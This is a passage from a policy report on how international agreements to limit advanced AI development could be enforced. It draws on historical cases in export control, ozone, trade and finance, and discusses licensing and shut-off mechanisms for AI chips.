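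Prison is the one penalty that a company cannot take on for its employees. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets with fines and imprisonment, and they suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. However, prosecutors would have to prove intent, and a researcher could plausibly claim to have misunderstood the draft's vague limits on research. In the United States, those limits might also conflict with free speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. The Supreme Court never decided whether the government can restrict knowledge that private citizens work out for themselves.

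### The White House accord

The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 contains none of these penalties. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia endorsed four layers of control: monitoring their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

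The pact's wording makes it unenforceable. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments points out that government lawyers would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody could prove a breach. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly.

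The signers of the AI accord have since made their commitments more specific. On 3 December they agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can at least check whether a company has met those deadlines. The accord may also gain some legal weight indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. An injured party, such as a hacked company, might then cite the accord in a negligence suit to claim damages, but this would not help another government enforce a limit on training.

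### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Khan network

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape large ship propellers with great precision. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, an informal group of Western governments that restricted exports to the communist bloc and left each member to punish its own companies. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model. An employee of the trading firm that handled the deal wrote to CoCom about the sale in late 1985, but the Japanese trade ministry accepted the company's denials, and prosecutors acted only in 1987, after American pressure. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended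 sentences.

The US Congress believed that the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter, and it considered the punishment absurdly light. In 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and, with some exceptions, barred federal agencies from buying from their parent companies for the same period. By then Toshiba's chairman and president had resigned, and Japan had raised its maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five. Congress could not retrieve the machines, and analysts disagreed about how much they had mattered, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. The American threat worked on Japan and Toshiba because both wanted to keep selling to the United States, and an AI laboratory that sold nothing there would have less to lose.

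Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran a Pakistani government laboratory that enriched uranium for bombs, built a supply network for other countries' nuclear programmes. From the late 1980s it sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using a trading company in Dubai, engineers from Switzerland and Germany, and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years and never let foreign investigators question him directly. Switzerland and Germany eventually convicted some of his suppliers. But Malaysia had no general export control law under which to charge the factory's owners, who said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

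Pakistan maintained that Khan had acted on his own. The 2001 articles weakened that defence, because they hold a state responsible for an official who exceeds his orders, provided he acted in his official capacity. But Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so other governments could not accuse it of violating that treaty.

The Security Council tried to close such gaps in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member, whatever treaties it has joined, to adopt "appropriate effective laws" that stop private actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. Malaysia, for example, passed an export control law in 2010. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members had reported on their laws by the time of the Council's 2022 review, but the reports are a weak measure because a government can list a law that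 nobody enforces. Controls have remained patchy, particularly on biological materials and the financing of weapons programmes. The committee that oversees the resolution offers help with drafting and training but cannot penalise a state that does nothing. A similar resolution on AI could quickly give every state the same minimum duty if no permanent member vetoed it, but poor states would need money and trained inspectors to carry it out.

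### Companies that move, and certified jurisdictions

A developer facing strict rules at home might move to a country without them. It could leave its chips where they are, because engineers in one country can run chips in a second for a company registered in a third. Article VIII of the MIRI draft forbids parties to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist prohibited research, so each state involved is responsible for its own part. Parties could also punish their citizens for violations abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to do. Neither rule covers a company whose staff, money and chips are all in countries outside the agreement. The draft therefore denies chips to non-parties, although smugglers will get some through.

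Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which an international organisation would certify states, rather than individual companies, if their laws and regulators met agreed standards for civilian AI. Certified states would refuse to import goods from uncertified states if the goods contained AI or their producers had used it, and could also refuse to export chips to those states. Governments that wanted to keep their export markets would then have a reason to regulate their own companies. Certification would not cover military AI, so a state could be certified without restricting its army's use of AI.

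Aviation provides some evidence that foreign restrictions can push a state to fix its regulator. The UN's civil aviation agency audits national regulators, and in 2015 it flagged serious safety concerns in Thailand. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, Thailand reorganised its regulator, and the agency removed the flag in 2017. A small state might react to a failed AI audit in the same way. Suppose it earns $300 million a year from hosting an unregulated laboratory and exports goods worth $20 billion to certified states. If certified states ban a quarter of those exports, and a fifth of their value is profit and wages that the country cannot replace, it loses $1 billion a year and would do better to regulate the laboratory.

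The proposal is weaker for products in which the use of AI is hard to detect. An inspector can ground an aircraft but cannot tell whether a factory used a forbidden model to design a pump. If the ban covered everything made with any help from AI, it would soon cover most trade, and importing states would be reluctant to apply it. Excluding the United States or China would cost the other members so much that a threat to do so would hardly be credible.

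Certification also can't guarantee that a state's controls will catch a determined company. Japan would probably have earned a certificate in 1981, because it had an export law and a ministry to enforce it, but Toshiba Machine lied to that ministry. Switzerland and Germany would have earned one too, despite the engineers who worked for Khan. Certification can identify a state with no controls, though. Malaysia would have failed, and that might have led it to adopt its export law years earlier.

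### Open weights and groups outside state control

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. The Commission could ask a provider to recall such a model under Article 93, and the provider could delete its own copy, but copies already downloaded to private computers around the world would keep working, and no regulator could retrieve them all. A penalty after the release can only deter later releases, so the regulator has to act before publication, which is another argument for licences.

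Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already released, and rely instead on the draft's limit on further training. A permitted, unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would take about ten weeks to reach that limit, and its owner could remove a model's safety training with far less computation. Regulators keep some control over the largest models, because serving many users takes many chips, which are easier to find than files.

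A state that makes every reasonable effort to stop a group that answers to no government has met its duty of due diligence, even if the group succeeds, so other states have no violation to punish. Since inspectors may miss a handful of researchers, Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers protection and asylum, which might persuade a member of such a group to come forward.

The case of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows that even a capable state can be slow to act. The sect recruited chemists, built a plant to make sarin and killed eight people with the gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. That November the police found traces of sarin's breakdown products near the sect's compound, but they were wary of moving against a registered religious organisation. They did not raid the compound until March 1995, two days after sect members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and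 killed more than a dozen people.

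## Compliance procedures in trade, ozone and finance

When a state breaks an agreement, other governments need to know whether it did so deliberately. Money and training can fix an unintended failure, but would be wasted on a state that cheated. Japan, for example, was slow to stop the cult Aum Shinrikyo, but its government had never decided to let anyone make sarin. Scholars disagree about whether deliberate or unintended violations are more common.

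### Why states break agreements

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They say states join only agreements that suit them, and civil servants then follow the rules by routine, so an official who wants to break a rule has to win an argument first. They attribute most violations to ambiguous text, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs, the best-known of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not compile the figures without help. This "managerial" school recommends clearer rules, technical aid and publicity.

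Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, just as a road system still works when some drivers go slightly over the speed limit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a treaty limiting missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of the country. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States could be patient because one radar did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would deploy a missile defence system.

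Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) gave the enforcement school's reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept that compliance is high but think it proves little, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. They judge a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. SALT II, for example, let each superpower increase its multiple-warhead missiles by 40%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues consider the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, also had the most violations. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth.

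Downs and colleagues model two states that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. In any single period, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A state will comply only if the other would respond to cheating by raising its own tariffs for long enough to cancel the gain. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of this punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

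This ceiling exists because states value the future less than the present. In the model, a gain next year is worth 95% of the same gain this year, so a state that permanently loses the treaty loses 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 19 times the treaty's yearly value. If the treaty is worth 3 units a year, a state loses 57 units if it collapses permanently, so it still gains from a violation worth 60. A government that valued next year's gains at 80% of this year's would lose 4 times the yearly value, or 12 units. Leaders who expect AI to transform the world within a few years might well discount the future this heavily.

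The MIRI draft would be a very deep agreement, since it would ban training runs of a size that companies were already carrying out when it was published. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most of its compliance problems would still come from disputes over how to count operations or from small states that lack inspectors, and a coalition should budget for lawyers and training for inspectors. If Downs and colleagues are right, the draft would need far harsher punishments than most treaties have, and ending it in response to a violation might not be enough. Both could be right about different members, since one country might be unable to find smuggled chips while another hides its own. But patience like that shown over the Krasnoyarsk radar would be hard to defend if a single hidden project could produce superintelligence.

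Downs and colleagues also mention admitting only states that will rarely want to cheat. A small group can then set and enforce stricter rules. An AI agreement that did this would exclude the states most likely to build forbidden systems.

### Ozone: aid with conditions

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to what the managerial school recommends. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the protocol's non-compliance procedure, which begins when one party submits written concerns about another, with supporting information. The secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint, and the accused state normally has three months to reply. Within six months of the complaint, the file goes to an Implementation Committee of ten parties, which meets twice a year and looks for an "amicable solution". The committee can visit a country only by invitation, and a state involved in a case cannot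 help draft the recommendation on it. The Meeting of the Parties, which includes every member, then decides what to do, and a contested case could easily take a year.

A state can also report itself, and the secretariat can raise a case based on the data it collects. The responses listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* range from technical and financial assistance, through formal cautions, to the suspension of treaty rights, including trade rights.

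Russia tested this procedure in 1995. It was the main supplier of ozone-depleting chemicals to at least 20 countries in the former communist bloc, and its economy was collapsing. In May it told the other parties that it could not meet the deadline of 1 January 1996 to stop producing and using several of the chemicals. According to *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996), the parties adopted both penalties and aid that December, over Russia's objections. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could export the chemicals only to certain former Soviet republics and had to ensure they were not resold. The parties recommended aid for Russia, but payments would depend on settling any questions with the committee. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that paid for such projects, also required the committee's endorsement.

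The export limit made the violation less profitable for Russia, and the aid offset some of what it would lose by complying. Russia still missed the deadline by a wide margin. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* records that it consumed 13,955 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1996, weighted by the damage each does to ozone, and expected to remain in noncompliance until at least 2000. But it did supply detailed trade figures, and some of the countries it named provided their own details, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*. Russia closed its CFC factories at the end of 2000 with money from foreign donors.

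The outcome is encouraging, although Russia never rejected the treaty's aims. Its case says little about a state that wants what the treaty forbids.

Even in easier cases, persuasion alone had limited effects. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, examined 16 cases in which the committee asked states to explain why they persistently failed to report data. Four did not cooperate, and half of those it questioned brought some data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. Mauritania complied almost at once when the parties threatened to cut off its funding. Victor concludes that soft methods work better with a "hard" edge. He also found that governments had refused to strengthen that edge, partly because many developing countries had joined to escape trade restrictions on non-members and did not know whether they could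 comply. A coalition that used access to chips to recruit members might face the same reluctance.

Downs and colleagues doubt that the Montreal Protocol required much of its parties at first. They cite economists who concluded that it mostly formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make. The objection is fair for the 1987 treaty, which required parties to cut CFC use only by half. It is weaker for the full phase-out adopted in 1990, and Russia's difficulties arose from that deeper commitment. The parties then turned to trade limits, as the enforcement school would predict.

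The procedure is still in use, and the committee held its seventy-sixth meeting in Bangkok in July 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). Much of the committee's work is routine, such as checking whether a country has justified a correction to its old data. The procedure can also be lenient about past violations. In 2009 Russia exported about 70 tonnes of a restricted chemical to a state that had not joined the relevant amendments. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* explains that the parties found Russia in noncompliance but took no further action because it had since tightened its regulations.

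### Trade: retaliation up to a limit

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives the injured state a right to retaliate. A government that thinks another has broken trade rules must first ask for consultations. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can take the case to a panel, usually of three experts. The losing side could originally appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the loser could block the ruling. Downs and colleagues argue that governments would not have accepted the WTO's deeper trade commitments without this change.

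The loser then gets a reasonable period to comply, usually up to 15 months. If it doesn't, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods, and arbitrators cap the amount at the trade the winner has lost. The cap keeps a dispute from turning into a trade war, but by the logic of Downs and colleagues it should be based on the violator's gain, because deterrence depends on that. If a subsidy earns a country 40 units and costs its rival 25, the permitted retaliation leaves the violator 15 units ahead. WTO retaliation also covers only the future, so the violator keeps what it earned during the case. The United States filed its complaint about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004 and did not win the right to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year until 2019.

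The threat of retaliation has sometimes worked against a major power. George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in March 2002, the WTO ruled against them, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against goods from politically important states, such as Florida oranges. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. The EU could make that threat because it bought so much from the United States. Antigua and Barbuda, which won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, had no comparable power. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend $21 million a year in protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property, but by 2025 it had not done so.

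The WTO's appeals system broke down because members appoint judges by consensus, so a single country can block appointments. American officials had long complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its mandate and missed its deadlines, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked all new appointments. On 11 December 2019 only one judge was left. Panels still hear cases, but the losing country can now appeal to a court without judges, and the ruling cannot take effect while the appeal is pending. Lawyers call this "appealing into the void". In December 2022 panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. The United States, which argues that panels may not review its judgement on national security, appealed the following month. The Biden administration and the second Trump administration continued the block through 2025, although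 about 130 members repeatedly asked to start filling the vacancies.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators, as a substitute for the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Japan and Britain joined later, but the United States and India did not. Since 2021 EU law has also allowed the bloc to retaliate, without the WTO's permission, against a country that blocks a ruling by appealing to the defunct body.

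The WTO's founders removed the losing party's veto over rulings but let any member block the appointment of judges, which led to the breakdown in appeals. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by letting judges stay in office until members replace them, and by letting a panel's finding take effect if nobody can hear the appeal. The dispute over national security would be harder to solve by drafting, because governments would probably claim that almost any large AI project is a matter of national security.

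### Finance: public lists and private banks

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has about 40 members and publishes 40 recommendations, on matters such as checking bank customers' identities. Although the FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, it and its regional partner bodies have persuaded more than 200 countries and territories to accept the recommendations.

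Enforcement by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) starts with a peer review. Officials from other countries read a state's laws, visit, and give separate scores for what the laws contain and how well they work. A state that does badly usually has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF negotiates an action plan with deadlines and puts the country on a public "grey list" of states under increased monitoring. The FATF updates the list three times a year and removes a country once inspectors confirm that it has carried out the plan. The FATF puts states with the most serious failings on a "black list". It tells banks everywhere to take extra care with these countries and can ask governments to restrict financial dealings with them. Myanmar was added to the black list in 2022, joining Iran and North Korea.

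Many banks become more cautious about grey-listed countries, although the FATF doesn't ask banks to avoid them. Extra checks cost money, and regulators have punished banks that skipped them. HSBC, for instance, agreed to pay the American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012. Because each bank acts to protect itself, no government has to take on the burden of punishing the listed state. This removes much of the doubt about whether a threat will be carried out, which weakens ordinary threats.

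The FATF put Pakistan on its grey list in 2018. In February 2020, days before an FATF meeting, a Pakistani court convicted the militant leader Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. Pakistan left the list in 2022 after completing a 34-item plan. It is not possible to tell from this case alone how much the listing contributed, because Pakistan was also seeking foreign loans.

Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) compares how soon listed and unlisted countries passed laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard. Listed countries did so faster, and international banks moved money away from them. However, the FATF does not list countries at random. Countries with weak laws have more room for improvement, so some of them might have adopted these laws without being listed. The comparison also covers only the passage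 of laws, which is easier than enforcing them.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which would be about $30 billion for an economy of $400 billion. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and used machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for. The estimate is hard to take as a forecast for any one country, because a government that loses control of its banks often has other troubles that scare investors, and no method is certain to separate the effects of them all. Robert Kudrle examined earlier lists in *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009) and found no consistent effect on tax havens' banking. The United Arab Emirates, a rich financial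 centre, attracted more foreign direct investment in 2022, the year it was listed, than in 2021.

Powerful states have largely escaped listing by the FATF. In its 2016 review, the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible score for failing to record who really owned American companies, but did not list it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members, who decide by consensus, had not agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia by the end of 2025.

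### What an AI agreement could borrow

Dunworth found that weapons treaties have made little use of methods from other fields, such as environmental law. Of the methods described here, peer review would be the easiest to adopt. Reviewers could check whether a state has outlawed forbidden training, employs inspectors who understand data centres and keeps a register of large chip clusters. Scoring results separately from laws, as the FATF does, would expose a government that passes a law but never enforces it. Reviewers would see little of a secret military project, though, so peer review would mainly test how well a state controls its companies.

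Graduated steps suit the same kind of failing. A poor country that registers its chips late should get money and a deadline before a penalty, and the Russian case suggests that states will report their own difficulties if doing so brings help. But all three procedures depend on the harm being slow or something the violator can undo. Ozone recovers over decades, and a country can lift a tariff. The FATF's observation period alone lasts a year, while 1,600 hidden chips could finish a forbidden run in a week, and nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. An AI agreement would therefore need a separate track for violations such as a large undeclared cluster, with the strongest responses available from the first day.

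Automatic market penalties are the most attractive feature of the finance procedures and the hardest to copy. AI developers borrow heavily to build data centres, so a public list of badly regulated countries might make lenders and insurers more cautious. If the list raised the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point, the borrower would pay $100 million more a year. That might persuade a company, or a small state that hosts one, to comply, but it would have little effect on a government that funds its own laboratory.

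Only a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a listed state would find it harder to replace those suppliers than to find another bank. But banks avoid listed countries to protect themselves, while a chipmaker that did so would lose a profitable customer and gain nothing. Its government would therefore have to order it to stop selling or make it liable for what buyers do. One government that granted exemptions could then undo the whole penalty, whereas one reckless bank among thousands makes little difference.

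The rules on oil tankers offer a model for linking a market penalty to something inspectors can see. Downs and colleagues report that from 1954 to 1978, an international limit on dumping oil at sea had little success because ships dumped it where nobody was watching. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine, and nearly all owners installed the tanks. A similar rule for AI would deny repairs, software updates and new chips to any data centre that could not show a valid registration for its existing chips.

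## Suspending a violator's benefits and access

An agreement can give its members benefits that outsiders lack, and the other members can withhold those benefits from a member that breaks the rules. Denying repairs and updates to an unregistered data centre is a small example. An AI agreement could offer voting rights, time on shared computers, access to advanced models, technical help, or licences to run chips.

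Losing some benefits would put little pressure on a violator. Assad's government in Syria did not open its chemical weapons records after losing its vote at the OPCW. In 2007 the IAEA's Board suspended 22 of about 55 technical aid projects in Iran, and Iran kept enriching uranium. Cutting off shared computing puts more pressure on a violator, because its hospitals and companies come to depend on it and the supplier can close an account within minutes. Access to a model on foreign servers is as easy to cut off, but the violator can often switch to a model whose weights anyone can download.

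### Running chips as the benefit

The main benefit under the MIRI draft is the use of AI chips. Article I allows only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues compare this to the nuclear bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons may use nuclear material for peaceful purposes if they accept inspectors. Most parties would have no votes to lose, because the Executive Council makes the decisions, but they could lose their data centres. If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it restrict the party's AI activities or make the party give up hardware. At 2025 prices, a country with 50,000 H100-equivalents could lose about $1.6 billion worth of chips and every service that runs on them.

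The draft does not stop non-parties from renting monitored chips in member states, though Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible addition. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found restrictions on non-parties' use of cloud computing only in this proposal. Their absence from the other seven is surprising, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer without entering the customer's country.

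### What the law allows

A government that never promised a benefit can withdraw it at any time. If it promised the benefit in a treaty, withdrawing it breaks the treaty unless the law provides an excuse. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, provides one when another party commits a material breach. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. The text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If a member of a treaty with many parties commits a material breach, the other parties may suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement, according to the text reproduced by AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization. A single party may also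 suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position.

Suspending part of an AI agreement can backfire, because Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases both sides from the suspended obligations. If the other parties suspended the limit on training, the violator could lawfully exceed it. The other parties would do better to suspend only the provisions that grant benefits, which Article 60 permits.

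Countermeasures provide another excuse, and they leave the violator's obligations in force. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the injured state must call on the violator to comply, announce its planned measures and offer to negotiate, although it may act first in an emergency. The harm must be proportionate to the injury. The state must choose reversible measures as far as possible and stop once the violator complies. It may not violate fundamental human rights.

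The International Court of Justice applied the proportionality condition in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting 80 to 90% of the river's water through a canal on its own territory. The court held that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

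Suppose a small state hides 1,600 chips in a warehouse. Under the agreement, a neighbour has promised the state the use of 5,000 chips in the neighbour's data centre, and the state's hospitals use 500 of them for diagnosis. The hidden cluster is a hundred times the permitted size, so the breach is surely material. Registering a cluster of 20 chips late would probably not be a material breach.

If the neighbour relies on Article 60, it must normally give three months' notice. If the small state objects, the two must look for a settlement, and after 12 months without one either can start conciliation. This is far too slow to respond to a run that takes a week, so the neighbour would have to use countermeasures or claim "special urgency", the convention's one exception to the notice period.

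As a countermeasure, the neighbour could close the accounts for 4,500 chips after demanding that the small state admit inspectors to the warehouse, giving 24 hours' notice and offering talks. Leaving the hospitals' 500 chips running would protect patients and make the measure easier to defend as proportionate. Closing the accounts would be reversible, since the neighbour could reopen them in minutes, but deleting the small state's stored data would not be.

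Once the small state surrendered the hidden chips, the neighbour would have to restore access, because countermeasures may be used to induce compliance but not to punish. A government that expects to lose access for only a few weeks if caught may think the violation worth trying. The treaty could authorise a harsher response, since Article 60 leaves a treaty's own rules on breach intact. For example, negotiators could agree that a party hiding a large cluster loses shared computing for a year on one day's notice. Governments could then suspend access without relying on the law of countermeasures.

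### Chips that need a licence

Closing accounts would not stop the 1,600 chips in the warehouse, so some proposals would require each chip to have a licence to operate. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a version called offline licensing, from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In a multinational version, several governments would hold secret cryptographic keys and use them to sign each licence, a short file that names the chip and an expiry date. The chip would check the signatures and stop working when the file expired. It would not need an internet connection, because someone could deliver the file by hand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such licences as remote off-switches that take effect if nobody renews them.

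The length of the licence determines how much computing a violator can do before its chips stop. A 30-day licence would let 1,600 chips complete about four runs of 10^24 FLOP each. A one-day licence would allow only about a seventh of a run, but a failure in the licensing office could then shut down hospitals and banks within a day.

If AI chips need signed licences to run, the number of signatures required determines who can be cut off. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant extra processor that could check licences and enforce other rules. They suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of those states would have to refuse to sign before anyone's chips stopped. This protects users from a hostile government, but a violator that holds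 a key could license its own chips. If every signature were necessary, any one key-holder could stop every licensed chip in the world. A compromise might require three signatures out of five, so that a violator with a key would still need two other key-holders to sign.

Licensing could also be used against chips that inspectors cannot find. A government might move 1,600 chips to a secret site and report them stolen. Aarne and Petrie point out that refusing to license the missing chips would make them useless and help restore other states' confidence.

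A government could also abuse a licensing system by refusing licences to a company it dislikes or to a foreign rival during a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips should always allow some basic uses, such as work on small clusters or running models that the authorities have already approved. They also worry that a hidden flaw in the licence check might let the bloc that designed it stop the other's chips, or let one state secretly free its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. To prevent this, two rival blocs could each build a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Testers could also examine one finished device in every thousand. If 1,600 devices had been doctored, the testers would have about an 80% chance of examining at least one, though they would still have to recognise the flaw.

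No international system of this kind exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a stricter version, in which a verifier approves each job before a chip will run it, as moderately feasible and two to five years away. Scher and colleagues also expect it to take two to five years to develop such mechanisms to the point where they could withstand attack by a capable state. Governments would then have to replace or modify existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Scher and colleagues think modification could take one to two years if governments already know where the chips are.

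Governments and chipmakers may also resist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that chipmakers might prefer one international standard to several national ones, but calls their participation the hard part. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

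### Shut-off switches and foreign sites

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches. Unlike an expiring licence, a switch works only if a command reaches the chip, so an owner might defeat it by disconnecting the building. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an option outside their draft, that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut the clusters off permanently. A government that used such a switch on mistaken evidence could not undo the damage, so it would need much stronger evidence than it would to let a licence lapse.

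Aarne and Petrie describe a milder arrangement in which each bloc could use licences to disable much of the other's computing. They expect governments to use this power rarely, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to use it to make the leader slow down or share its technology. The threat would be weak against small violations. If one side would gain 30 units by stopping a violation but lose 50 when its own chips were disabled in retaliation, it would probably tolerate the violation. Each side would be more tempted to remove the switches as war approached, and any attempt would alarm the other.

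Scher and colleagues also suggest putting key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The host would need the trust of both superpowers, enough electricity, and the strength to resist pressure from either. It could seize the chips or favour one side, and neither superpower would be likely to send its military computing there.

No AI agreement has such a site, but the IAEA has a loosely similar one. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply of reactor fuel fails. A state with unresolved safeguards problems cannot draw on it. The agency owns the uranium, so it can withhold fuel without seizing anything from the state.

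### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The United States tried exchanging benefits for restraint in the Agreed Framework, which it signed with North Korea in October 1994. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and was building two larger ones. It agreed to freeze all three, along with the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. A consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan was to supply the reactors and the oil.

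The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. The oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. That October, American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans had admitted it, though North Korea later denied having done so. In November the consortium decided to stop the oil shipments starting in December.

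North Korea responded by removing the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelling its inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted enough plutonium for roughly half a dozen bombs from about 8,000 used fuel rods that had been stored under the freeze, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

Supporters of the cutoff argued that continuing to send oil would have rewarded cheating. Critics replied that the United States should have kept the plutonium frozen while it negotiated over uranium. The critics had the better case on timing, because the CIA estimated in November 2002 that the uranium plant might be working by the middle of the decade, whereas North Korea could extract the plutonium within months. But the freeze might have collapsed anyway, since North Korea was already hiding its uranium programme and had received neither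 of the promised reactors.

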